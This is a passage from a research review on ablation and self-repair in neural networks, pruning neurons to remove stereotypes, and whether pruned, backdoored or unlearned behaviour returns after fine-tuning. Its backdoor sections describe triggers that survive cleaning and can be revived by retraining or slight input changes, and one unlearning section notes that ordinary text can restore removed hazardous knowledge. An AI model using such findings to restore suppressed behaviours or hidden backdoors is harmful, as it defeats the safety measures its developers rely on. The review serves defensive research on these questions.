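Zeroing neuron 3114 on the nurse prompt is almost the same as swapping in its activation from the guard prompt, which is already close to zero. Zeroing it on the guard prompt therefore changes almost nothing. The dose measures a change relative to the difference between the prompts, so a large dose isn't always a large absolute change. In the invented case, the activation falls by only 0.60, but the dose is far outside the range between the two prompts.

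Ahmad and colleagues tested four chat models on pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons accounted for just over half of the model's margin in favour of the right verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of doses and measured how much 81 later components contributed to the margin. Within the range from +1 to −1, they describe each contribution as a straight line:

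$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight, meaning that its contribution rises as the dose falls. Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin by 2.1 in the unmodified model (a dose of 1) and raised it by 1.1 at a dose of −1. A line through these two points gives a contribution of about −0.5 at a dose of 0. The same neuron would therefore seem to repair the margin by 1.6 at a dose of 0 and by 3.2 at a dose of −1, only because the second intervention changes the dose by twice as much.

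Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well, whereas the response of a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 30%, because they measured a margin between two answers and swapped a signal instead of removing a whole head.

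The account also affects the choice between zero and mean ablation. The dose from zeroing varies between neurons because it depends on how far a neuron's usual activation is from zero. Replacing activations with their mean over equal numbers of true and false statements gives an average dose of zero, but the dose for a single pair can still be large, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in these experiments. If zeroing seems to cause more repair than mean ablation, the reason may be a larger dose. Rushing and Nanda had already warned against zeroing because it can sharply change the length of the residual stream. Zeroing one last-layer head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token.

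Developers should therefore test the replacement value they intend to use, because setting neurons to their mean activations is a different intervention from pruning them to zero.

### What remains of self-repair

The dose account is consistent with the output often falling by less than the silenced part contributed. It fits the late feed-forward layers in the Hydra experiment well, since they were already opposing the leading token. It is unclear whether it also fits attention layer 20, because a layer's total can rise either when one head contributes more or when another opposes less.

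Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and chose the later components by the words they promote or suppress, so other kinds of component may behave differently. However, on the task where researchers first described backup heads, they found that seven of the ten attention heads they could test in GPT-2 Small followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. They accept that a component with no role in the intact model could still switch on after an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such components by removing the main set first and then checking which other components' ablation has a larger effect than before. It recovers the known backup heads in GPT-2 Small, and shows that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

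In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown of this compensation by source. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name in prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model has to continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads produced 0.97 of repair. Heads that normally suppress the retrieved name contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, as the dose account predicts. The net response of all other heads and feed-forward layers contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the rest. The 0.51 may include further counterweights, so not all of it is necessarily evidence of backups switching on.

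These responses reduce the effect of the removal on the output. In Pythia-12B, removing a contribution of 0.85 lowered the margin between the two names by 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive other heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by 0.88.

Compensation was much weaker in larger models. After similar damage, the three smallest Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, lost none of their margin on average. The three largest, with 2.8 to 12 billion, lost 54% to 68% of what the ablated heads had contributed. If bias neurons behaved similarly, a mask that did little in a 1-billion-parameter model might work considerably better in a larger one. It might also do more damage, because the larger model would compensate less for lost abilities.

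### Tests on bias and sycophancy

None of these studies measured how a network compensates for the loss of neurons behind a stereotype. Three of them ablated attention layers or heads, mostly while the model predicted ordinary text, facts or names. Ahmad and colleagues altered feed-forward neurons, but only while studying true-or-false verdicts. They suggest their account may extend to refusal and to the return of unlearned knowledge, but they didn't test either.

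Silencing neurons can disrupt a measurement taken at those neurons while barely changing the model's behaviour, as work on stereotypes shows. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, trained a classifier to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences by the activations in a model's attention heads. Removing about 5% of the neurons (here, single coordinates of a head's output) reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Yet zeroing the most influential neurons in the model itself moved the StereoSet stereotype score, for which 50 is ideal, only from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 Small and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama 3.2 1B.

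The classifier no longer detected the stereotype, but the models preferred stereotyped sentences almost as often as before. D'Souza attributes this to redundancy, because the vectors that enter the first layer already carry much of the signal. The experiment did not measure how later layers responded, so it cannot distinguish self-repair from the simpler explanation that the model may never have used the removed coordinates to choose its words. The classifier would have become less accurate in either case, because it lost the inputs it relied on most.

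A failed ablation is weak evidence of compensation, because the ablated components may not have caused the behaviour. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) silenced ten attention heads that a published method associates with unfair answers in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Unfair answers did not become rarer in any usable test. Silencing heads associated with fair answers turned 21 fair answers unfair across the two models and no unfair answers fair. Fair answers in this test were mostly refusals to choose between two groups. The networks did not compensate for this second ablation, so the first had probably missed the heads that cause unfair answers.

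Measuring behaviour requires reading the model's answers as well as checking its score. In one of Alam's tests on Llama, unfair answers seemed to fall by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the outputs could no longer be classified, so Alam excluded the result. Veloso and Schütze (2026) found in *GKnow* that silencing gender-bias neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B sharply reduced the models' ability to predict "she" after "woman", and that common bias benchmarks can fail to detect this loss.

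In studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, compensation varies widely. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding certain directions to a model's activations produced most of the sycophantic behaviour, but removing the same directions changed it by less than 7%. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), zeroing a single attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised accuracy by up to 44% on prompts that had all received sycophantic answers.

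Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found heads that help models resist a user's false claims. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. Replacing such heads' outputs with their average outputs also had an effect in a 7-billion-parameter model but not at 70 billion, which Pandey attributes to greater redundancy. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding that repair is weaker in larger models. The heads made up about 6% of the total in Gemma-2-2B and about 1% in the 70-billion-parameter models, and a network can contain many parallel routes without any of them responding to damage.

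The closest evidence on feed-forward neurons comes from *Perturbation Probing* (2026). In Qwen3.5-2B, silencing one neuron changed the answer to one prompt, silencing another changed two, and silencing both changed five. This could happen because each neuron compensates for the loss of the other, or because an answer changes only once its support falls below a threshold. Silencing ten neurons in the same model reduced the share of false premises it corrected from 51.5% to zero, so the rest of the network did not preserve that behaviour.

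To apply Gupta and colleagues' method to bias neurons, a researcher could silence the neurons, measure the remaining preference for "woman" after "nurse", and then repeat the test with later components held at the outputs they had before the silencing. The difference between the two results would show how much of the stereotype survives because the rest of the network compensates.

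## Retraining after neurons have been pruned

Test results for a pruned model reflect any self-repair, but not the effects of later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could bring back the suppressed behaviour in three ways. The pruned neurons could regain nonzero weights, other neurons could learn their function, or a little training could rebuild the original mechanism from parts that pruning left in place. Deleting the neurons or holding their weights at zero prevents only the first of these.

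### Pruning place names from small models

Lo and colleagues ran the first direct test on language models in January 2024. They fine-tuned three models to find names in news text and label each one as a person, place, organisation or something else. They then pruned the half of each model's neurons most closely tied to place names and retrained each model on the same task. The models were DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but its GPT-2 results cover 12 layers, which matches the smallest version, with about 124 million.

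Each layer has 768 neurons. The paper's numbering suggests that these are coordinates of the layer's output vector, not hidden units of a feed-forward block. Pruning half the neurons is a far larger intervention than masking about 0.1% of neurons, as Gamboa and colleagues did to reduce bias.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of real names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. A perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

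| Model | Neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2 | Random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Pruning removed nearly all of DistilBERT's ability, but the model regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. In one run, its score on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and then recovered to 0.941.

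However, Lo and colleagues retrained the model directly on the ability it had lost, with about 7,100 labelled place names in each epoch. Their experiment therefore shows that pruning does not stop a model from relearning what it is taught again. They didn't test whether a pruned behaviour can return when the new data doesn't teach it, which is the concern for a developer who prunes a stereotype and then fine-tunes the model to answer customers' questions.

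DistilBERT's recovery in two epochs was also only one epoch faster than its original training on the task, which took three. Without a comparison to a model that had never learned the task, trained on the same data for the same time, it is hard to tell whether anything left over from before the pruning sped up the recovery.

After the pruning, DistilBERT's score across all four kinds of name collapsed as completely as its score on place names. When Lo and colleagues instead pruned the half of the neurons most closely tied to people's names, the overall score fell to 0.037, almost the same as after the earlier pruning. They had disabled the whole task, so we can learn little from the recovery about how a single concept returns.

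The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Random pruning did more damage than pruning the neurons ranked highest for place names, so the ranking had not found the neurons this model needed most. A simpler explanation for the slower recovery after random pruning is that the model had more to recover, but Lo and colleagues treat it as a sign that models adapt in a special way to the loss of a concept. DistilGPT2 also ended above its original score in both cases, which suggests that it had not finished learning the task before pruning and that some of the recovery was ordinary further training.

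### Where the concept went

Lo and colleagues used two measures to follow the concept through the network. The first, saliency, is based on the difference between a neuron's average activation on place names and its average on other words. They ranked all neurons by the size of this difference, divided the ranking into groups of 100, and gave each group a score from 0 to 1, with the top group scoring 1.

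Since saliency is a rank, a neuron's score can rise without any change in the neuron. If the pruned half of the neurons stay inactive, they fill the bottom half of the new ranking. The other half must then score between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, even if retraining did not change them. After Lo and colleagues pruned neurons associated with people's names from DistilBERT and retrained it, the average saliency of the last layer was 0.872, up from 0.610. Much of that increase could be an effect of the ranking.

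They conclude that concepts move from later layers to earlier ones. The table shows what share of the neurons with a saliency above 0.5 were in each model's last layer.

| Model | Last layer's share, before pruning | Last layer's share, after retraining | Layer with the largest share after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 22.1% | 9.0% | 4 of 6 |
| DistilGPT2 | 25.8% | 7.8% | 5 of 6 |
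| GPT-2 | 0.8% | 11.2% | 12 of 12 |

DistilBERT fits the conclusion, but GPT-2 does not, since its last layer went from almost no share to the largest. The DistilGPT2 figures are doubtful because the paper's results for random pruning put the unpruned model's last layer at 7.0%, not 25.8%. One of the two tables probably has its columns swapped. GPT-2's last layer also started with a very small share, which makes 7.0% the more plausible starting point for DistilGPT2. If 7.0% is correct, the concept moved into the last layer of both GPT models, and only DistilBERT supports the idea that it moves to earlier layers.

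The second measure, similarity, compares what a neuron responds to before pruning and after retraining. Lo and colleagues took the five tokens that activated the neuron most at each stage, converted them into word vectors, averaged each set, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A score of 1 means the averages point in the same direction. Lo and colleagues treated anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

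Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons that already respond to words related to a lost concept are "primed" to take it over, and that they become more polysemantic when they do. For example, the top tokens for neuron 4148 in DistilBERT were originally "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs of retraining, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The neuron had responded to "Egyptian" from the start, and retraining added other words connected with places.

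The wider evidence for priming is weaker than this example. In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency also tended to have high similarity. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had high similarity whatever their saliency, so similarity did not distinguish the neurons that took over. A high score can also mean that retraining barely changed the neuron. In the experiment with people's names, average similarity was 0.925 at the input embeddings and only 0.043 in the last layer, where saliency was highest. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link between the two measures. The abstract of the version published in August 2024 is also more cautious than the preprint's. It limits the findings to the naming task and says they "suggest" polysemantic capacities, where the preprint had "demonstrates".

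### Whether the old neurons regrew

Lo and colleagues set the selected weights to zero, but do not state whether they kept them at zero during retraining. A figure caption suggests that they did, since it describes pruned neurons in DistilBERT as inactive. The average saliencies above 0.75 in that model's later layers are also what one would expect if the pruned half stayed inactive. However, the abstract describes tracking the concept "in pruned neurons during retraining", which suggests that those neurons could become active again.

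The DistilGPT2 percentages suggest that some pruned neurons became active again. The 25.8% figure corresponds to 672 neurons in the last layer, and the 7.8% figure to 210. These add up to 882, but the layer has only 768 neurons, so if both columns describe the same model, at least 114 neurons must have had high saliency both before pruning and after retraining. This holds even if the columns are swapped. Every neuron in the high-saliency group before pruning was in the pruned half, so at least 114 pruned neurons must have responded to place names again.

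Even this would not prove that their weights regrew, because a coordinate of the residual stream sums contributions from all earlier layers and can carry a signal even if one layer's weights for that coordinate stay at zero. For ordinary feed-forward neurons, the gradient equations show that whether the weights regrow depends on which of them are zero, so an experiment needs to report which weights were set to zero.

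The evidence that old parts return is clearer when training had damaged them without zeroing them. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers corrupted a model's ability to judge which number is greater by training it on bad data, then retrained it on the original data. After three epochs of retraining, an attention head that had dropped out of the mechanism had rejoined it, and a feed-forward block had regained its original function. The weights of these parts were probably still close to their old values, which would make the old mechanism the easiest to rebuild. Zeroing all of a neuron's weights removes that advantage.

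### Recovery when the pruned weights cannot return

Physically deleted neurons cannot regrow. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) deleted up to about 35% of the feed-forward neurons in every layer of four Qwen2.5 models, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and specialised in mathematics or programming. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on its specialised task. The last column of the table shows how much of the lost accuracy came back.

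| Model | Original accuracy | 35% of neurons deleted | After fine-tuning | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, programming | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% | 59% |
| 7B, mathematics | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 44% |
| 1.5B, programming | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% | 43% |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% | 47% |

The deleted neurons could not contribute to this recovery, so the rest of the network must have produced it. The adapters covered both the attention and feed-forward blocks, and the recovery could have come from either.

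Siam and colleagues ran the closest test on larger models. Unlike Lo and colleagues, they deleted the neurons that were least specific to the task, because they wanted a smaller model that still worked. In a separate experiment they deleted the most task-specific neurons, and accuracy fell to almost nothing once about 10% were gone. They do not report fine-tuning those models. Fine-tuning them would show whether a large model can relearn a skill after losing the neurons most closely tied to it.

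Siam and colleagues also did not test whether retraining on other tasks brings back a model's old conversational behaviour, which would resemble a developer's situation more closely. Deleting the less task-specific neurons changed the models' everyday conversation and answers to general questions more than random deletion did. Siam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on programming or mathematics, but report only how well they did on those tasks. If the old conversational behaviour had returned without any conversations in the training data, that would have been evidence of the kind of resurfacing that Lo and colleagues could not test.

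Other work also suggests that networks can often do without particular neurons with enough training. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) pruned neurons and residual-stream coordinates from Llama-3.2-1B, then trained the model to recover its performance. Removing random components worked roughly as well as removing those with the lowest attribution scores. The random sets must have included some components with high scores, and the retrained model apparently did not need them.

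This flexibility has limits. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) used "neuron" to mean a single weight. They ranked an image network's weights by size, removed a tenth of them at a time, and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. After every update they reset the removed weights to zero so that the Adam optimiser could not restore them. The networks could recover from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Without those weights, two ResNet networks stayed at about 10% accuracy on a ten-class test, which is no better than guessing.

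Further tests traced most of the permanent damage to a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that these weights occupy critical points in the network. Alternatively, the band may have contained the scales of the normalisation layers, which tend to be much larger than other weights and make up about 0.04% of ResNet-18 and 0.1% of ResNet-50. Holding them all at zero would block the signal throughout the network, and training the other weights could not restore it. LeNet, an older design without such layers, stayed above chance. Under either explanation, the pruning that training could not reverse had also made the network useless.

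### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor untouched

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a face-recognition system might identify everyone correctly except people wearing a certain pair of sunglasses, whom it identifies as one specific person. Backdoors are useful for studying removal because researchers know what the behaviour is and can measure how often the trigger still works.

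In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explained why further training on ordinary data may not remove a backdoor. In the networks they studied, the trigger activated neurons that stayed at zero on ordinary inputs. These neurons get no gradient from ordinary data, so their weights don't change. Their defence therefore first prunes the neurons least active on ordinary inputs, then fine-tunes the network to repair any loss of accuracy. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked.

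| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The results for speech and traffic signs fit the explanation. The traffic-sign backdoor counts as successful whenever the network gives any wrong label, so its success rate is harder to reduce to zero. The face-recognition result does not fit, because fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. Perhaps that backdoor depended on neurons that ordinary photographs also activate, at least weakly.

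Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also built networks in which the backdoor used the same neurons as ordinary inputs instead of dormant ones. Pruning alone failed on these networks. In face recognition, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on ordinary faces had dropped below 23%. Fine-tuning alone gave mixed results, although ordinary data now produced gradients for the neurons the backdoor used. After fine-tuning, the traffic-sign backdoor worked 41.9% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the version that used dormant neurons. The speech backdoor worked 52% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the dormant-neuron version, and the rate for faces was zero for both versions.

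Stereotypes probably resemble this second case, because the neurons behind them are active on a lot of ordinary text. Neuron 3114, for example, responds to a sentence about a nurse. Fine-tuning on ordinary text can therefore change these neurons, which may reduce or increase the stereotyping, but it tends to leave a dormant backdoor unchanged.

Language models can also have backdoors that survive ordinary fine-tuning. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested six ways of removing them by pruning attention heads. The best method depended on whether the trigger was a sentence structure or a writing style. Like *Fine-Pruning*, the paper measured whether the defence worked but did not establish whether the backdoor can come back.

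### Backdoors that return after cleaning

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether networks cleaned of backdoors stay clean when retrained. They applied five standard defences to image networks with backdoors. One defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), prunes neurons, and the other four fine-tune the network. They then retrained each cleaned network for five epochs on a small set of ordinary images plus a handful containing the trigger.

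They gave the same retraining to a network that had never had a backdoor. This control, which the experiment on place names lacked, shows how much a network learns from the new data alone. The table gives the average success rate of four backdoors in ResNet-18.

| Network | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Cleaned by pruning neurons (ANP) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
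| Cleaned by one of the four other defences | 0.7–3.0% | 87.3–98.3% |
| Trained on triggered images with correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The few triggered images taught the control network almost nothing, but they restored the backdoor in every network that a standard defence had cleaned. Those networks must have kept something from the original backdoor. Pruning did slightly better than the other defences, but not consistently. In a second set of networks, originally trained on more triggered images, the backdoor returned to 90.1% after pruning and to 78.2% after one of the fine-tuning defences.

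The last row shows that a backdoor can be removed more thoroughly. For that comparison, Min and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the trigger and could train the network to give correct answers when it was present, but real defenders rarely know the trigger. Developers who want to remove a stereotype are in a better position, because they can write prompts that bring it out and supply fair answers.

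To find out why most of the cleaned networks relapsed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each one with those of the original network:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{cleaned}}$$

At $t=1$ the mixture is the cleaned network, and lowering $t$ moves it back towards the original. With the standard defences, the backdoor tended to work more than 20% of the time once the mixture was over half original. In the network trained on correctly labelled triggers, the backdoor worked 2% of the time or less at that point, and began to return only when the original made up more than 80% of the mixture. Min and colleagues conclude that the standard defences leave the network too close to the original.

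They tested this explanation by designing a defence that pushes the weights further from the original network. At each step, it computes the gradient at a point partway back towards that network, where the backdoor is stronger, and uses that gradient to update the cleaned network. After retraining, the backdoor's average success rate was only 4.6%. With an existing defence that used the same kind of reconstructed triggers but lacked this step, it rose back to 92.1%. The extra distance therefore seems to matter, as well as the training examples.

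This warning applies particularly to pruning, because removing a small set of neurons leaves every other weight unchanged, and anything the selection missed remains at full strength. Eswar and colleagues' audit suggests that a selection can miss a lot. But the backdoor experiment cannot show how much of the relapse after ANP came from what the selection missed and how much came from pruned neurons that regrew. Repeating the retraining with the pruned neurons held at zero would separate the two effects.

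Min and colleagues found further evidence that traces remain. They reactivated the backdoors by slightly changing the input images, without retraining the cleaned networks. This raised the success rate by 66 percentage points on average, while the same changes had little effect on a network that had never had a backdoor. The cleaned networks' weights had not changed, so nothing in them could have regrown or taken over.

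### Traces spread across many neurons

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later looked for such traces directly in the weights of two larger models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which answer questions about images or describe them. The backdoors were in the adapter, a small network that passes information from the image encoder to the language model. For each weight matrix, the researchers broke down the change made by fine-tuning, $\Delta W$, into its main directions and compared these with the directions from a model fine-tuned on clean data.

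Most directions in LLaVA's adapter were within 30° of their clean counterparts, but one was consistently more than 70° away. If the columns of $D$ are the directions that do not match, the researchers remove them with

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \Delta W\,D\,D^{\top}$$

which leaves the rest of the weight change as it was. This lowered the success rate of all six kinds of backdoor to zero in both models, for both captions and questions. In the report's terms this is a permanent edit, but it changes many neurons slightly instead of silencing a few.

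The defences that Yang and colleagues used for comparison included three based on pruning: Fine-Pruning, ANP and a method that removes channels with unusually large effects on their output. After each of these defences, the squared size of the weight change along the backdoor directions was still at least 93% of its original value. A backdoor direction is a pattern in the inputs that many neurons can respond to, so deleting some of those neurons leaves the pattern in the weights of the others.

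The pruning defences were also unreliable at suppressing the behaviour. When LLaVA wrote captions, Fine-Pruning reduced one backdoor's success rate to 0.6% but left another at 86.9%. Even the first backdoor may not be fully removed, since backdoor directions can remain nearly intact when the success rate is low. Measuring what remains in the weights could therefore give developers an early warning that they wouldn't get from a benchmark score. This would be harder for a stereotype, because it usually comes from the original training, which leaves no clean version of the model for comparison.

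Developers who control the original training could avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance where a behaviour will be stored. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) masked gradients during training so that chosen examples updated only a chosen region of the network. Removing that region afterwards produced what they call "robust unlearning", even when they had labelled only some of the relevant examples. Developers who prune after ordinary training have to search for the relevant neurons and may miss some. Gradient routing reduces that risk, but developers must know before training what they will later want to remove.

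## Retraining after suppression learned by training

Developers often suppress a behaviour by training the model against it instead of choosing neurons to remove. When the target is knowledge, such as facts about a person, researchers call this unlearning. Training can weaken the neurons that produce the behaviour, or it can strengthen others that oppose them. In the second case, the original neurons still work, and the change acts like a mask that later training can remove. The suppression still looks as permanent as pruning, because the result is an ordinary set of weights.

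### Hiding a fact or erasing it

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to tell these two outcomes apart. (Yang also led the work on CRISPR, and the attribution score comes from there.) They count every coordinate of an attention or feed-forward projection's output as a neuron. If neuron $i$ has activation $h_{i,k}$ at token $k$, its contribution to the right answer $y$ to question $x$ is

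$$A_{i,k} = h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one that it opposes it. Yang and colleagues computed the scores before unlearning ($A$) and after it ($A'$). For each neuron they took the highest and lowest scores over all tokens and averaged the changes over the $n$ facts to be forgotten:

$$D_i^{+} = \frac1n\sum\Big[\max_k A_{i,k}-\max\big(0,\max_k A'_{i,k}\big)\Big]$$

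$$D_i^{-} = \frac1n\sum\Big[\min_k A_{i,k}-\min_k A'_{i,k}\Big]$$

$D^+$ is the support a neuron has lost, and $D^-$ is the opposition it has gained. Negative values of either count as zero. The invented numbers below describe two models with the same outward behaviour on a fact.

| | Before unlearning | Fact hidden | Fact erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that supports the answer | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
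| Neuron that opposes the answer | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Total | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Support lost, $D^+$ | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposition gained, $D^-$ | – | 0.5 | 0 |

If fine-tuning returns the opposing neuron to −0.1, the first model recovers the full +0.5, while the second recovers nothing because its opposing neuron never changed.

Yang and colleagues ranked the neurons by each measure and added up the largest changes. For most of the common unlearning methods they tested on Llama-3.2-3B, the gain in opposition was much larger than the loss of support. They call the neurons that gained opposition "spurious unlearning neurons". With one method, gradient difference, these were mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine what information moves between tokens. Few were in the feed-forward blocks, so someone who inspected only those blocks could miss most of the inhibition.

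The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the score depends on the slope of $P$ as well as on the neuron. For a choice between two answers, the slope is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is about 0.05 when $P$ is 0.95 and 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5. A neuron that already opposed the right answer could therefore seem to oppose it five times as strongly, even if its activation and weights had not changed. Supporting neurons would seem stronger too, and Yang and colleagues found that positive scores rose under gradient difference. Their measure records such a rise as zero loss, so the change in slope can add to the measured opposition but not to the measured loss of support.

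Training may also suppress a behaviour unintentionally. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) found that the reasoning model R1 behaved more safely after the neurons tied to reasoning were pruned. The paper infers that training for reasoning had left the model's safety mechanisms in place but stopped harmful requests from activating them. A developer who prunes neurons to suppress one behaviour could likewise remove neurons that inhibit another, and so bring it back.

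### Retraining on the forgotten facts

To prevent hidden inhibition, Yang and colleagues developed a method called SSIUU. It starts from gradient difference, which trains the model to do worse on the facts to be forgotten and better on a set of facts to be kept. At each training step $t$, SSIUU adds a penalty to this loss $L$:

$$L + \lambda\sum_{i:\,A_i<0}\left(A_i^{(t)}-A_i^{(t-1)}\right)^2$$

The sum covers every weight that currently opposes the answers to be forgotten, and it uses single weights to save computation. Because it penalises changes to these weights, training has to make the answers less likely mainly by weakening what supports them.

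They compared SSIUU with six other methods. Gradient ascent only trains the model to do worse on the facts to be forgotten. DPO trains it to prefer a refusal to the right answer, and NPO penalises the right answer without training the model to give a replacement. RMU scrambles intermediate activations. KLUE uses gradient difference but updates only 10% of the feed-forward neurons, chosen for their link to the facts.

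The facts were about celebrities, for example which country someone comes from, and each question had three options. After unlearning, Yang and colleagues retrained each model on either a tenth of the forgotten facts or 1,000 unrelated instructions. They then tested the models on the forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data, where all methods had started from 0%. The last column gives accuracy on other celebrity facts before retraining. The original model's accuracy on these was 89.22%.

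| Method | Forgotten facts, after retraining on a tenth of them | Forgotten facts, after unrelated instructions | Other facts, before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.42% | 16.71% | 58.41% |
| Gradient difference | 48.13% | 33.33% | 81.03% |
| DPO | 31.58% | 15.34% | 81.47% |
| NPO | 18.33% | 18.62% | 77.59% |
| RMU | 52.63% | 14.29% | 77.80% |
| KLUE | 57.14% | 28.33% | 81.68% |
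| SSIUU | 14.81% | 13.33% | 84.70% |

Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning once accuracy had fallen to 33%, the level expected from guessing, and then excluded the facts that the model still answered correctly. Accuracy on the remaining questions therefore started at 0%. If the model had truly lost these facts and retraining merely made it guess again, its accuracy would rise to about 33% without any knowledge coming back.

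The results for unrelated instructions give no evidence that knowledge returned in Llama, because the highest figure, 33.33% for gradient difference, is exactly what guessing would give. SSIUU was more stable, since its 13.33% means that most of its wrong answers stayed wrong, but the gap isn't evidence that it had erased more. The result for Qwen-2.5-3B on the same test is more worrying, because gradient ascent reached 63.64%.

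Retraining on a tenth of the facts restored some of the others, at least after gradient ascent. The forget set had only about 33 facts, so a tenth of it is three. The 68.42% accuracy after gradient ascent corresponds to 13 right answers out of 19, which guessing would match or beat about 0.2% of the time. RMU's 52.63% corresponds to 10 out of 19, which guessing would match or beat about 6% of the time. Yang and colleagues reduced the role of luck by averaging three runs, but in each run they reported the highest accuracy seen at any of three learning rates, which makes a lucky result more likely.

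KLUE changed only selected feed-forward neurons, yet its 57.14% recovery after retraining was about the same as that of gradient difference applied to the whole model. This gives some reason to doubt that choosing neurons carefully will make an edit last.

A further test by Yang and colleagues more directly supports the idea that the knowledge is hidden. They applied the model's output matrix to its intermediate layers to see whether each layer favoured the right answer over a random wrong one. A model with no information about the answer would favour the right one 50% of the time. After gradient difference, layers 18 to 27 favoured it only about 20% of the time, which is possible only if the model still contains information about which answer is right. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

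They repeated the retraining with invented facts about fictional authors, scoring answers by how much of the correct wording they contained. The original model scored 90, and answers paired with the wrong questions scored about 20. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised DPO and RMU to 87–88, the gradient-based methods to 44–49 and SSIUU to 32. Retraining on unrelated instructions left every method between 20 and 27, and SSIUU was no better than gradient difference. Some of the rise after retraining on forgotten facts could come from relearning how the answers are phrased. Giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen these authors would measure how much. Min and colleagues used this kind of control for backdoors.

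### How unrelated the new data can be

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, found that fairly ordinary text could undo unlearning. Their own method, K-FADE, takes a few large steps in a carefully chosen direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,G^{-1}\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the step size, and raising $L_F$ makes the unwanted text less likely. The matrix $G$ estimates how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's output on text it should still handle well. Multiplying by its inverse favours changes that have little effect on that output. K-FADE changes only feed-forward weights. In Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous biology from 64.3% to 30.1% (guessing gives 25%) and accuracy on general knowledge from 58.4% to 57.2%.

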